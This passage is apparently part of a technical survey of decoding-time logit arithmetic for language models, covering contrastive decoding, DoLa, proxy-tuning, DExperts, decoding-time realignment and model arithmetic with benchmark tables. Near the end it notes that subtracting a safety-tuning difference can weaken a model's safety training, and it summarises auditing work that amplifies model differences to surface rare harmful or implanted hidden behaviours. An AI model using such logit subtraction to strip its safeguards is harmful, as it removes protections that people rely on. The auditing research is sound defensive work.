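|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Top-k sampling (k = 50) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Top-p sampling (p = 0.95) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Human annotators also found text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from top-p sampling. On Wikipedia, they preferred it by 71% to 20% with GPT-2 XL and by 56% to 24% with OPT-13B. The advantage in fluency was smaller, at 42% to 38% for OPT-13B, and they found top-p sampling more fluent for stories generated with GPT-2 XL.

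Some of the benefit came from the search. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrast scores instead of searching, MAUVE for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia fell from 0.92 to 0.85, slightly below the 0.87 of top-p sampling. But coherence was still much higher than with top-p sampling, at 0.68 against 0.57.

The method didn't help with summarization. Subtracting a small summarization model gave lower ROUGE scores than ordinary beam search, probably because the most probable summary is already good.

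Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, disputed that contrastive decoding was the best method for open-ended text. Contrastive search, despite the similar name, uses only one model. It takes the few most probable tokens and penalizes each for how closely its internal vector resembles that of an earlier token, which discourages repetition directly. Four graders compared the two methods on 150 prompts, using GPT-2 XL, and chose the text more likely to have a human author:

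| Domain | Preferred contrastive search | Preferred contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | 65% | 33% |
| Stories | 67% | 32% |

Contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score in all three domains, so MAUVE and the graders disagreed. Su helped invent contrastive search, and there were only four graders, but the margins are large and consistent. There is fairly good evidence that contrastive decoding beats ordinary sampling, but not that it beats other ways of avoiding repetition.

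### Adding a strength setting

The original score uses the expert's probabilities only through the ratio and the mask. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead compute

z = (1 + β) z_expert − β z_amateur

and apply the same mask. This equals z_expert + β(z_expert − z_amateur), the formula for a prompt contrast with λ = β. At β = 0 the expert is unsteered, and as β grows the ranking approaches that of the original method. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes contrastive decoding in this form, so it is still in use.

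In the three-token example, B overtakes A when β reaches about 0.42. Without the mask, C would win only if β were above about 1.5. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that the mask's cutoff made little difference when β was below 1.

They tested LLaMA models without instruction tuning, using a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur and prompts with worked examples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the percentage of correct answers was:

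| Strength | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| β = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The gains didn't extend to every kind of task. With the 65B expert and β = 0.5, the scores were:

| Task | What it tests | Expert alone | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
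| ASDiv | Maths word problems | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| AQuA | Algebra, multiple choice | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| SVAMP | Maths word problems | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| StrategyQA | Multi-step questions | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 72.2 | 69.9 |
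| Bare arithmetic | Multiplication and subtraction | 58.4 | 57.6 |

Smaller experts lost more on CommonsenseQA, by 1.9 to 3.6 points.

O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast strengthens whatever the expert has learned and the amateur hasn't. It can't help with problems that are too hard for both, which would explain the results on MATH. It also gave no consistent gain on GSM8K when the examples in the prompt left out the reasoning steps. In 100 problems checked by hand, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while misunderstandings fell from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20. These differences are too small to prove much, but they agree with the separate arithmetic test. The contrast also made the model copy less of the question into its reasoning.

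The choice of amateur also mattered a lot. A fully trained 7B amateur lowered the 65B model's GSM8K score from 51.0 to 49.9, while a checkpoint of the same 7B model, saved a tenth of the way through training, raised the score from 51.0 to 57.0.

### When the two models' errors cancel

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, offer a simple model of why some amateurs help and others do harm. Imagine an ideal model with logits z*. The expert's logits are z* + e, where e is its error, and the amateur's are z* + a. Substituting these into the contrast formula gives

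z = z* + (1 + β)e − βa

The contrast leaves the ideal logits unchanged, because their weights, 1 + β and −β, add up to 1, but it changes the error. If both models err in the same direction and the amateur errs by more, subtracting the amateur's logits removes some of the expert's error. If their errors are unrelated, the contrast magnifies the expert's error and adds the amateur's to it.

Tao and colleagues assume that the errors follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and that the amateur's standard deviation is k times the expert's. They work out the cases of independent and perfectly correlated errors. For any correlation ρ, the usual rule for the variance of a difference gives

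error variance / expert's error variance = (1 + β)² + β²k² − 2β(1 + β)kρ

With β = 0.5 and k = 2, this is 2.25 + 1 − 3ρ, or 3.25 − 3ρ. Independent errors make the variance 3.25 times the expert's. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.55 times, and the contrast breaks even at 0.75. Perfect correlation gives 0.25. (The paper prints the bound for this case as a variance, but the expression is a standard deviation, which here is half the expert's.)

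You can use the same formula to find the break-even correlation for other settings:

| Amateur's error relative to expert's | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2 times | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 times | 0.63 | 0.88 | never |

This matches several of the results above. When the amateur is almost as good as the expert, subtracting it helps only if their errors are very highly correlated, and even then the gain is small. This could be why the fully trained 7B model made results worse. A much worse amateur works only at a low strength, because the subtraction overshoots at a high strength. With the same 1.5B amateur, the 65B expert did best at β = 0.25 and lost 6 points at β = 1, while the smaller experts did best at 0.5. A trigram model's errors are probably only weakly correlated with a large model's, so subtracting them mostly adds noise.

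These are only plausible explanations, since none of the papers measured k or ρ. The model also treats all tokens alike, although the errors on very rare tokens are much noisier, which is why the mask is needed. If the errors don't average to zero, their variance understates them. A smaller average error also doesn't guarantee that the right token ranks first.

### EpiCoDe: contrasting checkpoints of one model

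Tao and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning with little data. They trained four models for two epochs (passes through the data) on Chinese-language tasks in law, school maths and logic, and saved the weights after each epoch. Their method, EpiCoDe, first extrapolates the weights:

θ_extrapolated = θ_2 + μ(θ_2 − θ_1)

Here θ_1 and θ_2 are the weights after one and two epochs, and μ is a small positive number. EpiCoDe then uses the extrapolated model as the expert and the two-epoch model as the amateur. They also tested each half of the method separately. Contrast alone used the two-epoch model as the expert and the one-epoch model as the amateur. The figures are average accuracy across the three tasks, over ten training runs:

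| Model | Fine-tuned | Contrast only | Extrapolation only | EpiCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.8% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 52.2% | 52.6% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 57.7% | 55.8% | 58.5% |

EpiCoDe beat the fine-tuned model in 117 of 120 comparisons. Contrast alone was less reliable. On maths, it helped DeepSeek and the smaller Qwen model in only four of ten runs each. The gains were largest for Llama, which had seen less Chinese text than the others.

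The results on the choice of amateur are the most relevant to the error model. The two-epoch model, whose weights were closest to the expert's, was consistently the best amateur. Using the model from before fine-tuning as the amateur often gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, especially on maths. This seems to contradict the finding that an early checkpoint makes a better amateur for LLaMA. Tao and colleagues argue that models trained on plenty of data make similar errors even when their sizes differ, whereas with little data a few training steps can change the errors considerably. Their explanation is reasonable, but they inferred that the errors were similar because the weights were close.

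The two halves of EpiCoDe, extrapolation and contrast, may be less distinct than they look. For small changes in the weights, the difference in logits between the extrapolated and two-epoch models points in the same direction as the change in logits that extrapolation produces, so the contrast acts much like a larger μ.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, interpret the contrast as a prediction of what a larger model would do. If a token's logit rises from the amateur to the expert, it would presumably rise further in a model bigger than both. They prove that if each logit changes linearly with the log of model size, the contrast gives the logits of a hypothetical model of size

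s_expert × (s_expert / s_amateur)^β

apart from an overall scaling. (Their version sets the amateur's temperature to some T above 1, which is equivalent to β = 1/(T − 1).) For a 65B expert and a 1.5B amateur at β = 0.5, the hypothetical model has about 430 billion parameters.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on the linear assumption. As with Selective Prompt Anchoring, the formula extends a straight line beyond the two points that define it. Chang and colleagues show how this can fail when the answer is obvious. Suppose a question describes bees. The amateur gives "Bees" a logit of 5 and "Invertebrates" 0, while the expert gives them 6 and 5. On its own, the expert picks "Bees". At β = 0.5, the contrast scores "Bees" at 6.5 and "Invertebrates" at 7.5, so it picks the worse answer. The plausibility mask doesn't remove "Invertebrates", because the expert gives it more than a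 third of the probability of "Bees".

This account also explains why the two models should come from the same family. If their training data differs, the contrast extrapolates that difference along with the difference in size. For example, an amateur that mentions one politician unusually often would push the output toward a rival, regardless of the facts.

Their alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, fits a curve that levels off as model size grows. During training, it uses a token's probabilities in several models of increasing size to estimate the probability an infinitely large model would give. It then fine-tunes the amateur so that the ordinary contrast formula gives roughly that value, which means generating text still takes only two models.

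They tested it with Pythia 6.9B on QASC, a set of science questions, leaving out those where the right answer wasn't among the model's 20 most probable tokens. When the prompt included the relevant facts, which made the questions easier, the perplexity of the right answer was 5.70 for the expert alone, 5.69 with contrastive decoding and 5.02 with the new method. Without the facts, the figures were 8.13, 7.74 and 7.77. The new method did better than contrastive decoding only when the answer was easy to find, as you would expect if it fixes the problem with obvious answers. Even with the facts included, its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 87.4% against 86.2% for contrastive decoding.

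### DoLa: contrasting layers of one model

You can avoid the second model by using an earlier layer of the expert as the amateur. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the output layer to the vectors from intermediate layers to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. When a LLaMA model has to name the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later layers.

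At each token, DoLa compares the final layer's distribution with those from a set of earlier layers and picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most, using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. It then subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final ones and applies the plausibility mask with a cutoff of 0.1. It also penalizes repeated tokens, because long answers tended to repeat themselves.

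On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of written answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 points across four LLaMA models. When the models picked the best answer from a list, the 7B model gained 6.6 points, but the three larger ones changed by about a point or less. On GSM8K, DoLa raised the 65B model from 51.2% to 54.0%, while a two-model contrast with a 7B amateur lowered it to 44.0%. That comparison favors DoLa because a 7B amateur is too strong for this task. With a 1.5B amateur, O'Brien and Lewis raised the same model to 56.8%.

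### Using several amateurs

A single amateur may not share all of the expert's faults, so *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) uses several and combines them in one of two ways. Mean penalization subtracts α times the average of the amateurs' log-probabilities for a token. Consensus penalization subtracts α times the share of amateurs that rank the token among their top predictions.

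They tested GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B on the same three kinds of text as Li and colleagues. Annotators preferred text generated with three amateurs to text generated with one 57.6% of the time for coherence, but only 49.1% of the time for fluency. Generation took 3.7 to 3.9 times as long as greedy decoding, compared with 2.1 times for a single amateur. Including an amateur tuned on informal text raised the formality score of Wikipedia-style output from 0.74 to 0.81, but this use of an amateur is closer to steering an attribute with a pair of tuned models than to contrasting a stronger model with a weaker one.

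There are reasons to doubt these results. For ordinary contrastive decoding on news, the paper gives a diversity of 0.65 and a coherence of 0.52, whereas Li and colleagues reported at least 0.92 and 0.69 for the same models and similar measures. The stated penalty strength is also only 0.1, so under the consensus rule a token that every amateur favours would lose at most 0.1 from its score, which lowers its odds against an unpenalized token by about 10%. It's hard to see how removing so small a penalty could reduce diversity from 0.69 to 0.61, as reported.

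### Current models

Most of the evidence comes from models that are several generations old, and the reasoning results come mainly from models without instruction tuning. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the contrast changes in newer models. The experiments paired Llama 3.1 8B with a 1B amateur, Qwen3 8B with a 1.7B amateur, and a tuned Llama model with its untuned version, and tested each pair on GSM8K and a multiple-choice knowledge test.

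At each position, they took the token that the contrast ranked first and compared its log-probability in the two models. The difference was below 0.25 at 64.4% of positions and below 1.0 at 81.1%. At β = 0.5, a difference of 0.25 adds only 0.125 to the token's score, which multiplies its odds by 1.13 against a token that both models rate equally. So at most positions, the contrast raises the chosen token's score only slightly. It could still change the choice by lowering a competing token's score, which this measurement doesn't capture, and a few changed tokens can alter the answer to a maths problem.

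That work aimed to speed up contrastive decoding with speculative versions that leave its output distribution unchanged, so the measurements don't establish whether the contrast improves current models' answers. *LightReasoner* (2025) criticizes contrastive decoding for running both models on every token and for needing a large gap in ability between them. It uses the contrast outside decoding instead. Researchers dispute the gains from related methods in image and audio models. For a recent instruction-tuned model, the older GSM8K results justify a trial on your own task, starting at a β of about 0.25 and including questions that the model already answers correctly, because the contrast can make those answers wrong.

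## Adding the difference between a tuned and an untuned model

Contrasting a large model with a small one mostly picks up differences in ability. If the two models are the same size and one has had extra training, the contrast picks up what the training changed. You can then add this change, the tuning difference, to the logits of a larger model that never had the training:

z = z_large + α(z_tuned − z_untuned)

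As with a prompt contrast, every model continues from the same chosen token. Tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes far less compute than tuning a 70-billion-parameter one, so the method is attractive if it gives a similar result to tuning the larger model directly.

### Why the change might carry over

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derive the formula by treating fine-tuning as the problem that Cohen and colleagues start from, which is to maximize a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best distribution is

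P_tuned(response) ∝ P_untuned(response) × exp(r(response)/β)

So fine-tuning multiplies the probability of each response by a factor, which is P_tuned/P_untuned up to a constant. You can compute this ratio for any model before and after tuning, even if the training had no explicit reward. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small model's ratio and taking logs gives the formula above with α = 1.

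By definition, a tuned model's probabilities equal the untuned model's times the ratio of the two. The method assumes that tuning the large model would have produced about the same ratio as tuning the small one. This is reasonable for complete responses, because two models trained perfectly on the same reward and penalty would both have the ratio exp(r/β). It is less reasonable for single tokens, because a token's ratio depends on how the response is likely to continue, and a small model may fail to finish a solution that a large one could.

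Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Here is a version with invented probabilities:

| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Factor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.86 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.12 |

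The small tuned model outputs a place, as it should, but doesn't favor the right city over other cities. The large model gives the right city a much higher probability than other cities, but is even more likely to output the year. The combination outputs the right city.

### DExperts: a wanted and an unwanted model

DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the logits of an anti-expert, a model tuned on unwanted text, instead of those of an untuned model. To reduce toxicity, they tuned GPT-2 models on online comments that people had rated, using about 160,000 toxic comments for the anti-expert and 1.4 million non-toxic ones for the expert. Both models learn to write like internet commenters, but subtracting the anti-expert's logits from the expert's cancels most of that shared style.

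They steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations for each. The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective, an automatic scorer, rated at least one continuation toxic. (They ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it is so slow.)

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Expert on its own | 46.4% | 40.6 |
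| More pretraining on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, smallest pair | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, largest pair | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The smallest pair reduced toxicity as well as the largest, although the text was less fluent. A pair trained on far less data, including only about 650 toxic comments, did about as well as GeDi. Steering also lowered the share from 51.5% to 11.1% on a GPT-3 model whose interface showed the researchers only the 100 most probable tokens.

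Human judges saw a smaller effect. When they compared single continuations, they picked DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. This is partly because a single continuation of a harmless prompt is seldom toxic anyway. Also, the training comments came from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, so Perspective probably scores toxicity by the same standard used to label the training data.

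The sentiment tests show why the method needs both models. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, DExperts produced positive text 36% of the time and GeDi 27%. Subtracting a negative model without adding a positive one did so only 4% of the time. The positive model on its own reached 44%, but it was trained on film reviews and tended to steer every text toward films.

### How much of direct tuning the method recovers

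Mitchell and colleagues applied the formula to general instruction tuning and called the method emulated fine-tuning. They used three model families. With Llama 2, for example, they added the difference between the tuned and untuned 7B models to the untuned 70B model. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. The combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from replacing the small tuned model with the large tuned one.

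They also did the reverse, adding a large model's tuning difference to a small untuned model. This mostly made answers more helpful, while using a larger untuned model mostly made them more accurate. These results fit the common view that models learn facts in pretraining and learn how to answer in fine-tuning. The accuracy scores are rough, though, because GPT-4 and paid annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

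Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same formula on standard benchmarks and called it proxy-tuning. They steered Llama 2 models of 13B and 70B with the 7B pair and set α to 1. These are the 70B results:

| Test | Untuned 70B | 7B chat model alone | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
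| GSM8K school maths | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 13B and 88% at 70B. These figures overstate the benefit of steering, because the untuned models often don't try to answer the question. The 7B chat model on its own closes about 87% and 76% of the same gaps, so steering the larger model added about 4 points at 13B and 12 at 70B. Mitchell and colleagues' 70% figure isn't comparable with these because it is measured from the small tuned model. By that stricter measure, proxy-tuning the 70B model closed only 31% of the gap on school maths.

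When writing answers to TruthfulQA questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model was truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and the two were almost equally informative. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing the weights can damage what a model learned in pretraining, while steering leaves it intact. When they varied α with the 13B model, truthfulness kept rising up to α = 2.0, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the model decline more questions.

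The weakest results were on code. The small pair was a 7B Llama 2 and a version with extensive further training on code. The figures are the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts:

| Model | HumanEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| Proxy-tuned 13B | 65.7% | 42.8% |
| Directly tuned 13B | 78.6% | 56.9% |
| Proxy-tuned 70B | 70.7% | 50.6% |
| Directly tuned 70B | 89.2% | 67.6% |

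In three of the four comparisons, the 7B code model does better by itself. Rearranging the formula as z_tuned + (z_large − z_untuned) suggests why. The method adds the difference between a large and a small general model to the small code model. That difference contains general knowledge, which helps with trivia, but little that a code specialist lacks.

Tuning for a single task worked better. A 70B model proxy-tuned with a 7B model trained on trivia questions scored 62.7%, almost the same as direct tuning (63.1%) and well above the small model (55.8%). For school maths, the scores were 53.9% with proxy-tuning, 67.9% with direct tuning and 40.6% for the small model.

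### Passing long reasoning to a larger model

Reasoning models write out long solutions in which they try approaches, check results and go back to fix errors. Training a large model to do this is expensive, but small reasoning models are freely available. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, steer an untuned 32B Qwen2.5 model with a 1.5B reasoning model and the maths model it came from. They call the method ThinkLogit and set α to 1. The figures are average accuracy over eight attempts:

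| Test | 32B alone | 1.5B reasoning model | ThinkLogit | 32B with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.6% | 16.2% | 22.5% | 45.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 19.2% | 35.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2% | 51.2% | 62.2% | 76.9% |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7% | 47.5% | 55.3% | 72.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.9% | 28.9% | 41.8% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.3% | 36.2% | 54.1% | 75.4% |

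The combination beat both of its parts on every test, though on AIME 2025 it barely beat the small model. On average it closed 30% of the gap to a 32B model trained on 800,000 reasoning examples, and 45% of the gap to one trained on 1,000.

Longer answers alone don't explain ThinkLogit's gains. Inserting "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, or showing it one long worked example, also lengthened its answers but gave lower accuracy than ThinkLogit.

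Zhang and colleagues then trained the small model further on 10,000 pairs of maths solutions in which one of the two models was right and the other wrong. This raised the average from 42.5% to 43.5%, but the programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. A 7B reasoning model was a much better guide than the 1.5B one and raised the AIME 2024 score to 35.8%, but the comparison leaves out the 7B model's own score, so it's unclear whether the 32B model contributed anything.

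Adding a tuning difference helped less when the larger model was already a reasoning model. The difference between two small models, identical except for reinforcement learning, raised a 32B reasoning model's score from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. Each AIME has 30 problems, and the gains amount to about four and seven more correct answers out of 240, respectively.

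Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyThinker*, did the same for questions about images, using α = 0.5. They steered 32B and 72B Qwen2.5-VL models with three different 7B reasoning models. The results for the guide that did best overall, VL-Rethinker, were:

| Test | 32B alone | 32B steered | 32B directly trained | 72B alone | 72B steered | 72B directly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
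| MathVista | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| MMMU (knowledge of many subjects) | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |

The other two guides were less dependable. One of them, OpenVLThinker, raised the 32B model's MathVision score from 38.4% to 40.8%, although it scored only 25.3% on its own. But it lowered the 72B model's score from 38.1% to 36.2%.

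A smaller experiment suggests that the kind of training matters. Two 2B models learned spatial reasoning from the same data, one by imitating answers and the other by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model scored higher on its own, at 61.0% against 58.4%. But when Xiao and colleagues used each to steer a 7B model that scored 62.7% unsteered, the 7B model scored 62.5% with the imitation-trained model and 66.3% with the reinforcement-trained one. Reinforcement learning may change a model's behavior in a way that transfers better to other models, but the experiment compared only one pair of 2B models.

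### What the small pair gets wrong or can't supply

The subtraction cancels mistakes that the small model made equally before and after tuning, but any mistake that tuning introduced or strengthened is added to the large model's logits. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large model favours Paris over Beijing by seven to one. If tuning had raised the small model's odds of Beijing against Paris tenfold, the combined model would favour Beijing.

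A high strength α makes this worse. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, values from 0.1 to 1.0 generally helped, but as α approached 1.5, the large model's accuracy fell toward the small model's.

The small pair can also pass on a habit without the ability to use it well. In one problem, ThinkLogit needed to recognize that a family of line segments traces out a particular curve, but it missed this. It spent over 1,000 tokens rederiving the same conditions in different words, then guessed. In a problem about a game played with tokens, it correctly worked out that 21 was a winning position but then listed it as a losing one. This error hid the pattern it needed, so it went back to checking positions one by one.

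The pair also can't supply much knowledge that the large model lacks, unless the small model learned it during tuning, and even then the large model may gain little. Liu, Han and colleagues tried to update GPT-3.5 on recent news by training a 7B model on articles retrieved for the test questions themselves. The small model's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 37.2%, but GPT-3.5's rose only from 54.2% to 56.5%. The MMMU results fit this too, since none of the three guides gave a clear gain and direct training didn't help much either.

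### Safety tuning and cleaner training data

A pair of small models can also capture the change from safety tuning, so one pair can protect several larger models. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) compares a small base model with a safety-tuned version of it at each token and steers the large model according to how far the two diverge. The paper reports that with an extra model of only 1 billion parameters, jailbreak attacks almost never succeeded against several large models, with little loss of helpfulness. Subtracting a safety-tuning difference instead of adding it can weaken a model's safety training.

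*Detoxification for LLM* uses a toxic model to clean training data, so the final model needs no steering. A Qwen2.5 model is instructed to rewrite hateful text while keeping its meaning. As it does so, the method lowers the logits of the tokens whose probability a 0.5B model tuned on hate speech raises most. The penalty grows as the two models' predictions diverge. The method makes several attempts at different temperatures and keeps the rewrite that best combines low toxicity with similar meaning.

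After GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned on the cleaned text, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The method also gave the best results on 7B-class Llama 2, OPT and Falcon models, against baselines that included DExperts, prompting alone, and prompting with ordinary contrastive decoding.

The penalty is proportional to the absolute value of the toxic model's raw logit, which is odd because adding the same constant to all of that model's logits would change the penalties but not its predictions. A difference in log-probabilities wouldn't have this problem.

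### Changing the strength of preference tuning afterwards

Preference tuning trains a model on human judgements of its answers, with the KL penalty β described above. The model barely changes if β is too high, and learns to exploit flaws in the reward if β is too low. Finding a good value normally means training several models.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, get the other values from a single training run. They mix the model from before preference tuning with the model from after it:

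z = z_before + λ(z_after − z_before)

This raises the factor exp(r/β) to the power λ, which gives exp(λr/β), the factor that training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced. With λ = 2, for example, this estimates the model you would have trained with half the penalty. Both sets of logits come from models of the same size, so the method doesn't need the effect of tuning to carry over from one size to another. The result is approximate because real training doesn't find the exact optimum and the formula works one token at a time.

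To check the estimates, they trained a summarization model with β = 0.1, then retrained it with penalties from 0.01 to 0.2. Another language model compared summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. The estimated and retrained models performed similarly, even at λ well above 1, and the results from both showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

Text quality limits how high λ can go. When a PaLM 2 model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, it added claims of its own at λ near 0 and kept to the list at λ = 2. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. The method also doubles the time and memory needed, so Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using it to find a good penalty and then retraining once.

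### Amplifying the difference to find rare bad behaviour

Values of λ above 1 exaggerate whatever the training changed, including changes nobody intended. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) use this for safety testing in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. (Goodfire is an AI interpretability company.) Training can make a model behave badly in rare circumstances that standard tests miss, and users then discover the problem after release. Their method, now also called logit diff amplification, samples from

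z = z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

Suppose a harmful reply starts with a particular token, and fine-tuning raised that token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. You would need about 10,000 samples to see it once. At α = 1, the formula multiplies the token's probability by another 100, so you would need only about 100 samples.

Amplification wouldn't have helped in this example if the harmful reply had been equally likely before fine-tuning, because the difference would have been zero. The amplified rate also doesn't measure how often the real model misbehaves. For that, you can take the reply you found and compute its probability under the ordinary fine-tuned model. Some amplified replies will be so unlikely that no user would ever see them.

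Later work looks for more selective comparisons. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) amplifies the difference between outputs that follow two contrasting lines of reasoning, and tests a base model and a version adapted to a specialist domain. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) argues that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base doesn't isolate the unusual changes an auditor is looking for. It proposes a decoding method that amplifies logit differences without access to the weights. For auditors who have the weights, it proposes keeping only the main direction of the weight change, where deliberately implanted behaviours were concentrated.

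## Model arithmetic: several models, prompts and classifiers in one formula

Prompt contrasts, contrastive decoding and tuning differences all add and subtract log-probabilities from a few model runs. Model arithmetic, a framework by Dekoninck and colleagues, treats them all as solutions to one optimization problem, so you can combine them freely. You write a formula such as 2M_formal − M, where M is the base model's log-probabilities and M_formal is the same model's log-probabilities when prompted to write formally. The software evaluates the formula for every token and samples from the result.

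### The problem that a formula solves

Suppose you have next-token distributions Q_1 to Q_n from different models or prompts, and you give each one a weight λ_i. Model arithmetic looks for the distribution P that minimizes

Σ_i λ_i KL(P‖Q_i)

A positive weight pulls P toward Q_i, and a negative one pushes it away. To solve this, write out the KL divergences and collect the terms, with S for the sum of the weights:

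Σ_i λ_i KL(P‖Q_i) = Σ_x P(x) [S log P(x) − Σ_i λ_i log Q_i(x)]

Now let P* be the distribution proportional to exp((1/S) Σ_i λ_i log Q_i(x)). The right-hand side equals S × KL(P‖P*) plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so if S is positive, the best choice is P = P*:

log P(x) = (1/S) Σ_i λ_i log Q_i(x) + constant

The solution is therefore a weighted average of log-probabilities, and S is the normalizing factor that makes it an average.

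If S is negative, the same algebra turns the problem into maximizing a KL divergence, which has no useful solution. If S is zero, the log P term disappears and the best P puts all its probability on a single token. The original contrastive decoding score, expert minus amateur, has S = 0, which is why it needs a plausibility mask.

Averaging log-probabilities amounts to multiplying probabilities, which favours tokens that every model finds acceptable. Here is an example with two models at equal weight, next to a plain average of their probabilities:

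| Token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average of logs | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Model 2 gives C its highest probability, but Model 1's low probability for C lowers the combined result. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) places both averages in one family. The product minimizes the divergence from the combined distribution to each model, and the plain average minimizes it in the opposite direction.

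### Weights that differ between tokens

The general theorem lets each weight depend on the token. Dekoninck and colleagues replace λ_i with a function f_i(x) inside the sum:

D_i = Σ_x P(x) f_i(x) log(P(x)/Q_i(x))

The P that minimizes the total of these terms is

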